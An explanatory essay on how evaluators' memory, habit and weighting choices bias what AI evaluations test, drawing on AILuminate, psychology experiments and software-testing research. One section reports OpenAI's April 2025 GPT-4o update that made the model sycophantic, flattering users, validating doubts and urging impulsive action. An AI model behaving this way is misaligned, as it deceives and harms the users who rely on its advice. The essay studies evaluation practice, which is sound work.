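# How human judgement biases the choice of what to evaluate in AI models

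## The decisions made before any test is run

Developers, governments and companies that buy AI evaluate models to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and whether they suit a particular use. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. An evaluation is usually a set of tasks, such as questions to answer or programs to repair, with a rule for scoring the model's responses. Somebody has to choose those tasks from the enormous number of things a model might do, and decide how much each one counts. Imperfect memory, habit and sometimes a stake in the result can bias these choices in ways that running the test carefully cannot correct.

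AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, illustrates how many choices developers make before testing. The non-profit association MLCommons developed version 1.0 with the AI Verify Foundation, which makes testing tools (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). The benchmark is meant to give non-technical people a single grade to help them decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. The developers had to choose a construct, the abstract quality that the test should measure. They chose a chatbot's resistance to prompts that try to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses, and divided it into 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, defamation, indiscriminate weapons and specialised advice. A working group agreed on the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers.

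The tasks are 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps secret to discourage developers from tuning their models to them. Each is a single message in English from a user who either asks outright for something harmful or knows the simpler tricks for getting round a refusal. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the standard, and the score is the percentage that do. Each category has 1,000 prompts, so it makes up a twelfth of the overall score. A libel counts as much as instructions for nerve gas, even if nobody at MLCommons thinks the two are equally serious.

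The last decision is where to set the pass mark. For the top grade, "Excellent", no more than 0.1% of responses may violate the standard, or 12 in 12,000. The lower grades depend on a comparison with a reference, which is the worse score of the two best-scoring small, fairly open systems. A system gets "Good" if its violation rate is between half and one and a half times the reference's. So "Good" means about as safe as the best small, fairly open systems of the day, and a buyer who reads it as "safe enough for my customers" is adding their own judgement. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products that use language models, separates this decision from the choice of what to measure and how, and argues that anyone who sets a threshold builds in values about acceptable performance.

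### From purpose to score

These choices have a natural order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, sets it out for outside evaluators. They should first establish why they are evaluating at all, then define the construct, then check that the tasks really measure it, and only then select from the benchmarks on offer. The purpose, in the Network's words, "shapes every decision that follows". The Network also wants evaluators to acknowledge what they have excluded. (Educational testers have a formal procedure for the same chain, evidence-centred design.)

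A mistake in an early decision about what to test carries through to the results. In AILuminate's specialised advice category, graders check whether advice on medicine, law, money or elections carries a disclaimer, and are told not to judge whether the advice is true. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose but tells the user to consult a doctor therefore passes. Using ten times as many prompts would measure the rate of disclaimers more precisely but would still not detect the wrong doses. Ghosh and colleagues themselves list inaccurate medical advice among the things the benchmark does not test.

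Burden and colleagues point out that developers, regulators and adopters all speak of "capability evaluations", but developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters want to know whether it can automate particular tasks. Many adopters have no evaluation staff. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that they fall back on ready-made tools, which rarely address the questions they care about most. Adopters who do this also take on the purposes those tools were designed for.

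Whether a set of tasks is a good choice also depends on the claim it has to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical system that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That 75% score is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability.

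### Basic terms

The examples in this table concern an invented chatbot that answers customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The person or organisation that decides the scope and runs the tests | The chain's quality team |
| Evaluation scope | The set of abilities, behaviours and requirements that an evaluation covers, with the weight each receives | Dosage questions 50%, refusals 30%, tone 20% |
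| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models | 400 dosage questions with an answer key |
| Capability | What a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well | Spotting a dangerous drug interaction, given the patient's full list of medicines |
| Propensity | What a model tends to do across a stated range of situations | How often it names a dose without asking the patient's age |
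| Requirement | A statement of what a system must do, or must not do, for a given use | It must send anyone who reports an overdose to the emergency services |
| Construct | The abstract quality a test is meant to measure | Trustworthiness with patients |
| Construct validity | The degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is named after | Whether a high mark on the 400 questions justifies the word "trustworthy" |
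| Coverage | The share of a stated list of abilities, behaviours or risks that a set of tests examines | The team lists 20 risks and tests 12 of them: 60% |
| Omission | Leaving out of the scope something the evaluator would accept as relevant if shown it | Nobody thought of breastfeeding mothers, and the team agrees at once that they belong |
| Splitting bias | The tendency of a criterion to gain weight when it is listed as several parts | Privacy counts for more once addresses, prescriptions and card numbers have separate lines |
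| Capability elicitation | Getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of | Rewording the prompt and allowing more reasoning until the dosage score stops rising |
| Requirements elicitation | Finding out from people, documents or other sources what a system must be tested for | Interviewing pharmacists and reading old complaints |

Coverage is measured against a list, so the pharmacy team's 60% doesn't reflect any risk missing from its list of twenty. Requirements elicitation, which is work with people and records, is easy to confuse with capability elicitation, which is work on the model.

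### What "bias" means here

Writers on AI evaluation use "bias" for several faults. One is a model treating people differently without good reason. MLCommons has supported work on a test for this that uses pairs of prompts differing only in gender, such as one about a girl who might do ballet and one about a boy who might. The testers compare how positive the two responses sound.

A grader is biased when it misjudges answers in a consistent direction. MLCommons uses several language models as a jury because a single one might favour systems from its own developer. It also tuned the jury to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so the jury wrongly flags many harmless ones. Other graders are too lenient. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a comparison of scoring methods for AI agents, a language model acting as judge passed all 11 cases in which human labellers confirmed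 that an agent had committed itself prematurely.

Evaluators can bias an evaluation when they choose its scope, before any model has answered or any grader has marked. AILuminate's standard and prompts are in American English and follow US cultural norms. AILuminate had no public comment period, and it leaves out the expert attacker who adapts to a specific model. Those decisions would still affect the results if the model were fair and the grader made no mistakes. Even a test for model bias can have a biased scope. The ballet project covers only binary gender stereotypes that researchers have documented in English-speaking American settings. Bias here doesn't imply bad faith. An evaluator who simply forgets things will still be wrong in a consistent direction if the forgotten things have something in common.

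### The scope error as a formula

Suppose an evaluator could list every task relevant to the purpose. Give each task *t* a relevance *r*, with all the relevances adding up to 1, and let *s* be the model's score on the task, between 0 and 1. The value that matters is

$$U=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{all relevant tasks}} r_t\,s_t$$

The evaluator actually tests a smaller set, assigns weights *w* that also add up to 1, and reports

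$$M=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chosen tasks}} w_t\,s_t$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the scope error:

$$U-M=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{omitted}} r_t\,s_t\;+\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chosen}}(r_t-w_t)\,s_t$$

The first sum is the contribution of the omitted tasks. The second is the effect of wrong weights on the included ones. (A chosen task with no bearing on the purpose enters the second sum with a relevance of zero.)

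Suppose coding has relevance 0.3 and the model scores 0.9 on it, translation has relevance 0.3 and a score of 0.8, and safe advice has relevance 0.4 and a score of 0.5. Then *U* is 0.27 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.71. An evaluator who tests only coding and translation, weighted equally, reports an *M* of 0.85. Omission contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.20, and misweighting contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × 0.9 + (0.3 − 0.5) × 0.8 = −0.34. The sum is −0.14, so the reported figure is 0.14 too high.

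In this case, the −0.34 is a result of the omission, not a separate mistake. The evaluator balanced coding and translation correctly, but weights must add up to 1, so leaving out safe advice raised each of their weights from 0.3 to 0.5. When the remaining tasks keep their correct proportions, the total error equals the omitted task's relevance times the gap between its score and the average of the rest, which here is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.85) = −0.14. Omitting a task is therefore harmless if the model does as well on it as it does on average on the rest, but the evaluator can't know that without testing it. Wrong weights can also mislead when no task is missing. If the test includes all three tasks at weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, *M* is 0.79, which is still 0.08 too high.

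Leaving tasks out of a test can change which of two models ranks higher, as well as their scores, so it can mislead even someone who only wants to pick the better one. For example, a second model might score 0.8 on coding, 0.7 on translation and 0.9 on safe advice. It would trail the first model on the two-task test, 0.75 to 0.85, but lead on the full list, 0.81 to 0.71.

Weighted sums of this kind are a standard way to define performance. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, defines average performance as the sum, over all tasks, of each task's probability times the expected result on it. He notes that research teams often choose the problems on which they test their own method, and can bias the probabilities so far that the average becomes a best case. He also defines a worst-case measure, the lowest score on any task. This measure suits serious dangers better, because good results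 on other tasks, such as translation, do not make up for a catastrophe. Omitting a task from a worst-case measure can make the model look better than it is, but never worse. In the example, the true minimum is 0.5 and the measured minimum is 0.8.

One of the best-known measures of AI progress also depends on the choice of tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon in terms of a distribution from which the tasks come, so a different mix of tasks could give a different horizon. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families of related problems, and METR chose to reduce the influence of the large families when it fitted its curves, which is sensible but still a judgement.

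The damage may grow once developers train towards a score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. They derive conditions under which optimising the incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Their result is a theorem and they did not study benchmarks, but a benchmark with omissions is an incomplete objective for anyone who optimises against it.

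### Relevance to whom?

Relevance is a matter of judgement, though the formula treats it as a known value. A software company and a suicide-prevention charity will rate the relevance of safe advice differently, and no experiment would show that either is wrong. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that benchmarks are "made, not found" and inherit the priorities and omissions of the communities that build them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes benchmarks as normative artefacts that encode trade-offs, such as between accuracy and fairness. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that the people who have the power to determine how AI is evaluated also build the systems and gain from their adoption.

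In the philosophy of science, *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* discusses the argument that scientists must make a value judgement to select among problems, but describes it as unsatisfactory. One can object that choosing a question comes before the science and doesn't affect the findings. Even if that objection holds elsewhere, it fails for a benchmark average, because the reported number depends on the weights.

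The objection is right, but it doesn't show that relevance is just whatever weights the evaluator used. If it were, no choice of scope could be mistaken, yet evaluators do make mistakes that they regret when someone points them out. Scope choices mix factual error with value judgement. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova calls statements with this structure "mixed claims". They are empirical generalisations about something, such as health or well-being, whose definition relies on a normative standard. "This chatbot is safer than that one" is an example. Alexandrova argues that science should keep such claims and develop principles for using them legitimately.

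The simplest way to tell a mistake in scope from a disagreement about values is to show the evaluator what is missing. If the evaluator accepts it as relevant, the scope was wrong by the evaluator's own standard. MLCommons treats social bias as a hazard and has people working on a test for it, so leaving it out of AILuminate version 1.0 was a gap by MLCommons' own standard. Sexual content, by contrast, can raise a disagreement about values. The AILuminate standard lets implementers switch that category off where an application's users want such material, and two people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether implementers should.

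The weights in an evaluation depend on both facts and value judgements. An evaluator can check chat logs to find how often customers ask a pharmacy chatbot about children's doses, and guessing 1% when the answer is 15% is a factual mistake. But deciding how bad a wrong dose for one child is compared with a thousand rude replies takes a value judgement. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article on science in social policy, argues that people who handle uncertainty without explicit, analytical methods fail to separate fact from value and end up in unnecessary disputes. Evaluators can apply a simple method of this kind by recording their factual estimates and value judgements separately.

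It also helps when evaluators give their reasons. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in production, gives six occupational domains equal weight, although human resources has 11 tasks and procurement and operations has 23. Each human-resources task therefore counts about twice as much as a procurement task. The stated reason is that an agent must be competent in every domain to be ready for production. A firm that wants an agent only for procurement can see that this reason does not apply to it and reweight the domains. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* argues that the legitimacy of value judgements depends on this sort of openness, as well as on including the relevant parties and attending to conflicts between values.

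If the parties still disagree, the evaluator can recompute the result with each party's weights. In the example with two models, the second scores higher overall whenever safe advice has a weight above 0.2, regardless of how the remaining weight is split between coding and translation. A charity that gives safe advice a weight of 0.6 and a regulator that gives it 0.3 would therefore choose the same model without having to settle their disagreement. A software company that gives it 0.1 would choose the other model, and better data on the models' scores will not change that choice.

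## Why people leave out criteria they care about

Psychologists can measure what people leave out by asking them what matters to them, then showing them things they didn't list and asking whether those matter too. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, did this with business students, asking about decisions in their own careers. An evaluator who lists what to test in an AI model does a similar job, writing down from memory what a good result would include.

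### Listing objectives from memory

In each of three experiments, participants first wrote down every relevant objective they could think of for their decision. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and matched the ticked items to the ones they had written. The researchers counted a ticked item as "recognised" if it matched nothing the participant had written, meaning that the participant cared about it but had not thought of it. Finally, participants ranked or rated the ticked items by importance.

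The first group were full-time MBA students, who imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school. They had all made that choice in real life, so they should have known what went into it. But they thought of fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked, and 71% missed at least one of the five they ranked highest.

Students who have just seen the gaps in their own lists might rank their own ideas higher to look competent, or rank the missed ones higher because the researchers seem interested in them. In the second experiment, with executive MBA students, Bond and colleagues waited a week before asking for the ranking so that participants would remember less clearly which ideas had been theirs. This group did worse, with 35% having missed their most important objective.

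In the third experiment, first-year students who were still looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives. The researchers told them to come back to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people and sent a reminder halfway through. The students still missed more objectives than they listed. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave the objectives they listed an average importance of 7.4, and the ones they only recognised later 6.8.

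| Participants | Decision | Ticked as relevant | Thought of unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 MBA students | Business school, already chosen | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students | Business school, already chosen | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 MBA students | Summer internship, not yet chosen | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People were more likely to remember the objectives that mattered most to them. Objectives they had forgotten but then recognised made up 56% of everything the first group ticked, but only 28% of their top fives. Even so, if the internship students' ratings are treated as relevance weights, the objectives they forgot carry about 52% of the total. An evaluator who forgot that much would misstate a model's overall score by about half the difference between its average results on the forgotten and the remembered criteria.

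Keeney saw something similar as a consultant in 1995, when he began helping Seagate, a disc drive maker, set objectives for a software company it was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and society if they had said little about them, and sent each one a written list to correct. The average executive named 14 of the 39 specific objectives on the combined lists, or 36%, and only one named more than half. All 12 mentioned something about building a good software organisation, but only one mentioned the company's contribution to society.

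When the executives saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the students' private ticks, because people in a meeting may accept an objective they wouldn't have chosen alone. But the executives were knowledgeable and motivated, with plenty of time and an interviewer to prompt them, so indifference is unlikely to explain their short lists.

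### Does a checklist invite ticking?

A sceptic could reply that people tick things because they are there. Someone who ticks freely will seem to have forgotten a great deal.

Bond and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that participants simply called every listed objective important. Participants were anonymous, so they had little reason to try to look thorough, and they ticked only about half of the items on offer. In the internship experiment, the researchers also added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the list that each student rated. It averaged 2.9 out of 9, compared with 4.7 for a real but unpopular objective, improving one's communication skills, and 6.8 for the recognised objectives. The bogus item appeared only at the rating stage, so we don't know how many students would have ticked it, but its low rating shows that they didn't call everything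 in front of them important.

The first experiment did not suggest that laziness explains the omissions. If participants had stopped writing too soon, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, but the correlation between list length and new items recognised was slightly positive (0.18, not statistically significant). Participants also matched their lists generously, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. One, for example, counted having multicultural colleagues as the same objective as meeting senior managers.

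Part of the effect may be persuasion rather than forgetting, because reading an objective could make people start to care about it. The internship students rated their objectives about five days after returning the checklist, which should weaken that influence but might not remove it. The size of the gap also depends on the master list, which the researchers wrote. A longer or more finely divided list would probably have produced more recognised items. The finding that people forget half their objectives therefore applies to lists of roughly thirty items, and it would be a mistake to apply the figure directly to AI evaluation. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

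### Gaps that reviewers miss

Experiments with fault trees suggest that colleagues who read a draft also miss what its author forgot. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that break down a failure into its possible causes, to assess risks. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and examined how they responded when whole branches were missing.

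The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Both groups read a warning that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Anyone who allowed properly for the removed branches would have added those branches' share of failures to "all other problems".

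*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprinted the results. The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems".

| Who judged the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
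|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 garage mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When the same three branches were removed, students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems", while mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but these numbers suggest a larger difference. The mechanics' correct figure comes from 13 colleagues who saw the full tree, and with so few mechanics the difference could be due to chance. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, though they still did not adjust completely. So it is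 worth asking an expert to review a list, but the expert's approval doesn't establish that the list is complete.

A follow-up experiment found that people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. If readers of AI safety reports react in the same way, a report that leaves out a type of danger could make a system seem safer overall. (Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two, which affects weights more than omissions.)

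### Why the missing items don't come to mind

People may reasonably trust a shortened fault tree because they assume that a competent engineer drew it and included the big causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this explanation, called credibility, against two others, availability and ambiguity. Under availability, people judge how common something is by how easily they think of examples, and they think of fewer examples from a branch that is missing. Under ambiguity, some causes fit more than one branch. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could belong under "battery" or "starting system", so someone who doesn't see a starting-system branch may reasonably count it under "battery".

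To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed people coming up with causes separately from sorting them into categories. They could trace none of the error to credibility. Availability was a broad cause of it, and ambiguity added to it where the categories overlapped. These results supported the original researchers' summary, "out of sight, out of mind", except that people had put some of the causes they seemed to forget into a different category. AI evaluations also have many overlapping categories. A reader who sees a heading such as "harmful advice" may assume that it includes bad financial advice, even if no test under that heading mentions money.

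People can also feel they have run out of ideas when they haven't. In *Ease of Recall*, people who had to list many reasons for a car's failure found the task harder than people who had to list few, and then assigned a smaller share to "all other problems". They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few reasons were left. This mainly affected people who knew little about cars, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. A team new to a field should therefore be wary of ending a brainstorm just because suggestions have stopped coming.

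Availability also affects what people forget. Slovic and colleagues report that Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Judged frequencies had a correlation of about 0.70 with newspaper coverage, though Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers may also follow their readers' concerns. If AI evaluators draw on memory in the same way, they will tend to leave undramatic problems off their lists.

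### Tests that expect the program to work

Software testers do a job much closer to AI evaluation, and they tend to leave out cases that might show the program doesn't work. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments with testers of varying expertise, which found substantial evidence of a "positive test strategy", where testers choose cases that would support the hypothesis that the program works. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

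Many of these omissions seem to start with the written specification. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) had people talk aloud while they tested, and found support for the idea that the specification drives testers' hypotheses. Suppose a specification requires a booking form to accept one to eight passengers. A tester who books seats for three is checking behaviour that the specification describes, but it may not cover what happens when someone types a word into the box or presses "submit" twice.

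*Confirmation bias and time pressure*, by Salman, Turhan and colleagues, measures the bias by comparing how many tests people design that are consistent with a specification and how many that are inconsistent with it. In the original experiment, graduate students designed functional tests, which check what a program does, from a requirements specification. The researchers also examined whether time pressure made the selection more one-sided. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of confirmation bias among pathologists working with AI, time pressure made no significant difference. Salman and colleagues later repeated the experiment three times, twice at outside sites.

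That null result is somewhat surprising, because *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites studies in which time pressure made criminal investigators and people judging legal cases rely more on their existing beliefs. But it fits the internship experiment, in which students who had a whole week to think still listed only half of the criteria they cared about. Teams that blame a tight deadline for their narrow set of tests may find that a longer one doesn't broaden it much.

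Checking that a program does what it should is sensible, since most users do ordinary things most of the time, but it causes harm when it replaces other tests. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of research, reports that confirmation bias in testing increases the number of defects in finished software. A pharmacy evaluating its own chatbot would show this bias if it asked only clear questions about medicines in its catalogue, and never one about a misspelt or discontinued drug.

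Having a language model design the tests doesn't necessarily help. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* presents preliminary evidence that GPT-4, now an old model, also showed confirmation bias when it designed functional tests. The paper proposes having several AI agents work on the tests together to reduce this bias, but it doesn't yet have results for this approach.

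### How far this applies to AI evaluators

None of these experiments studied people choosing what to test in an AI model. The listing experiments apply most directly when one person drafts a scope from memory. Bond's participants knew their subject, the internship students had a personal stake and a week to think, and the Seagate executives had professional reasons to be thorough, yet they all left out criteria they cared about. An AI specialist's expertise, commitment or time to reflect may therefore not prevent the same omissions.

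People who list their criteria separately and then combine the lists should miss fewer criteria than any one of them would alone. The Seagate executives' combined list was almost three times as long as the average executive's. Combining lists helps less when people overlook the same criteria, as colleagues who trained in the same field and read the same papers may do.

The comparison is also weaker because the students were the final authority on what they wanted from an internship and only had to recall it. An AI evaluator has to anticipate what will matter to other people, including users in situations the evaluator has never encountered. Some omissions will therefore come from ignorance rather than faulty recall. A version of Bond's experiment with AI evaluators would miss any behaviour that no one has yet imagined, because nobody could have put it on the master list.

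The fault-tree percentages are at best an analogy for AI evaluation. In those experiments, the group that saw the full tree provided a standard for judging everyone else, but AI evaluators have no full tree. The software experiments study the work most similar to AI evaluation, but an ordinary program usually has a specification that defines a correct result. A criterion such as "The chatbot should be supportive without being flattering" is much harder to turn into a pass or a fail.

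Some writers match each known bias in AI systems to a human mental shortcut. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) attributes the use of unrepresentative datasets partly to availability, since developers use the data closest to hand. This is plausible, but a developer might also choose that data because it is free or because a deadline is near, and the dataset would be just as unrepresentative. To show that a mental shortcut was responsible, someone would have to observe how developers choose their data.

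### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An important criterion can go untested for reasons other than forgetting. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of how it missed the problem before release.

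OpenAI had run automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, but also examined answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage patterns with those for the old one.

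None of the evaluations OpenAI required for release specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not become part of the release process, and nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy. But staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI had explicitly discouraged sycophancy in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI would have learned nothing new from a master list like Bond's, because it had already recognised the criterion and written it down.

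Leventhal and colleagues stress the importance of complete and thorough specifications. A complete specification helps only if someone checks that each line has a test and that a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI, for example, had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch directly.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good results from both the automated evaluations and the A/B test. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a commentator on AI, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the vibe checks.

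The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. People often enjoy flattery, so a model could do well in an A/B test because it was sycophantic. The update had also introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating, so OpenAI was to some extent testing the model on what it had just trained it to do. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. The automated evaluations depended less on users' approval, but OpenAI says they were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour.

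It is easier to side with the testers in hindsight. Experts who talk to every new model will sometimes feel uneasy about one that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI's account doesn't include how often that happens. If it is common, blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would hold back many acceptable models. But OpenAI could have delayed the update while it worked out what felt off to the testers and wrote a test for it.

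OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for this more than they had even a year earlier. Better procedures might not have closed that gap. Flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone debugging a spreadsheet, so testing for sycophancy had become more important while OpenAI's list of tests stayed the same.

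## How dividing a list into categories sets the weights

Even when a criterion is on an evaluator's list, it can count for too much or too little. People tend to give a criterion more weight when the list splits it into several items. Averaging benchmark scores has much the same effect through arithmetic alone, because each extra test on a subject increases that subject's share of the total.

### Splitting bias in people's judgements

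In the fault-tree experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. If people who evaluate AI models react in the same way, adding a second privacy heading will raise the weight of privacy more than listing many examples under one heading.

Decision analysts often draw a "value tree", which divides a goal into objectives and each objective into measurable attributes. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) asked people to weight the attributes in trees that divided three objectives into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. Listing an objective's parts doesn't change what it covers, so its total weight should stay the same, but people gave significantly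 more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. Someone who weighted every attribute equally would give an objective a third of the total weight when all three objectives had one attribute each, and half if that objective alone were split into two.

The bias appeared with several methods of weighting. It was somewhat weaker when Weber and colleagues derived the weights from people's judgements of whole options than when people weighted each attribute separately. A pharmacy chain could try the whole-option method by asking staff to rank several imaginary chatbots, each with a full set of strengths and weaknesses, and working out the weights from the rankings.

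Weber and colleagues think that attributes stand out more, and come to mind more easily, when a list spells them out. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* proposes a different cause. The numbers people give attributes may mostly reflect the order in which they rank them, and only partly how much more they care about one than another. Converting those numbers into shares of 100% then distorts the weights.

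For example, someone might score the importance of accuracy at 100, privacy at 80 and tone at 50, which gives privacy 80 points out of 230, or 35%. If the list replaces privacy with addresses, prescriptions and card numbers, the same person might score them 80, 70 and 60, because each still seems less important than accuracy and more important than tone. Privacy now has 210 out of 360, or 58%. It would keep its original weight only if the three scores added up to 80.

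Splitting can also have the opposite effect. If the three parts look trivial on their own and get 20, 15 and 10, privacy falls to 23%. The experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences* found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, also object that earlier researchers drew conclusions about individuals from averages across large groups. So nobody can predict from Weber's result how a particular evaluator will react to a longer list. The average matters more to a committee that sets its weights by averaging its members' answers.

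### Estimates of how often things happen

Some weights depend on estimates of how likely an event is, and the way a list divides the possibilities affects these estimates too. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, call this "partition dependence". In five studies, they found that people's estimates were biased towards giving every event on the list the same probability. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

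A simple formula for this is

$$p=\lambda\,\frac{k}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,q$$

where *q* is what the person would say without the bias, *n* is the number of items on the list, *k* is how many of them belong to the event in question, and *λ* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 to 1.

Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and a pharmacist believes that 20% of a chatbot's serious mistakes will be wrong doses. On a list with only "wrong dose" and "everything else", the pharmacist's estimate will be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 35%. On a list of five kinds of mistake, with wrong doses as one item, it will be 20%. If the evaluator then lists children's and adults' doses separately, making six items, the total estimate for wrong doses will rise to about 27%.

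An evaluator who suspects this bias can ask for the same estimate using two different lists. If the answers differ, the formula gives *λ*, and then *q*. In the example, the estimates of 35% and 27% differ by 8 percentage points, while the equal shares (one half and one third) differ by about 17, so *λ* is about 0.5. This assumes the bias is equally strong on both lists, which may not be true. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops a model for correcting importance weights, which similarly assumes that people start from equal weights and adjust too little.

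Partition dependence may also explain part of the earlier fault-tree results. The shortened trees had four branches, so an equal share for "all other problems" would have been 25%, well below the 44% to 61% it should have received. But people gave it even less than 25%, so something else must have contributed.

### How extra tests change an average

Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in honesty, and model B scores 80 and 75. With one test of each, B has the higher average, 77.5 to 75. If the evaluator adds more mathematics tests and each model repeats its first mathematics score on them, the averages change as follows.

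| Mathematics tests | Honesty tests | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0 | 77.5 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 80.0 | 78.3 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 82.5 | 78.75 | A |

With *n* mathematics tests and one honesty test, A's lead is

$$\frac{90n+60}{n+1}-\frac{80n+75}{n+1}=\frac{10n-15}{n+1}$$

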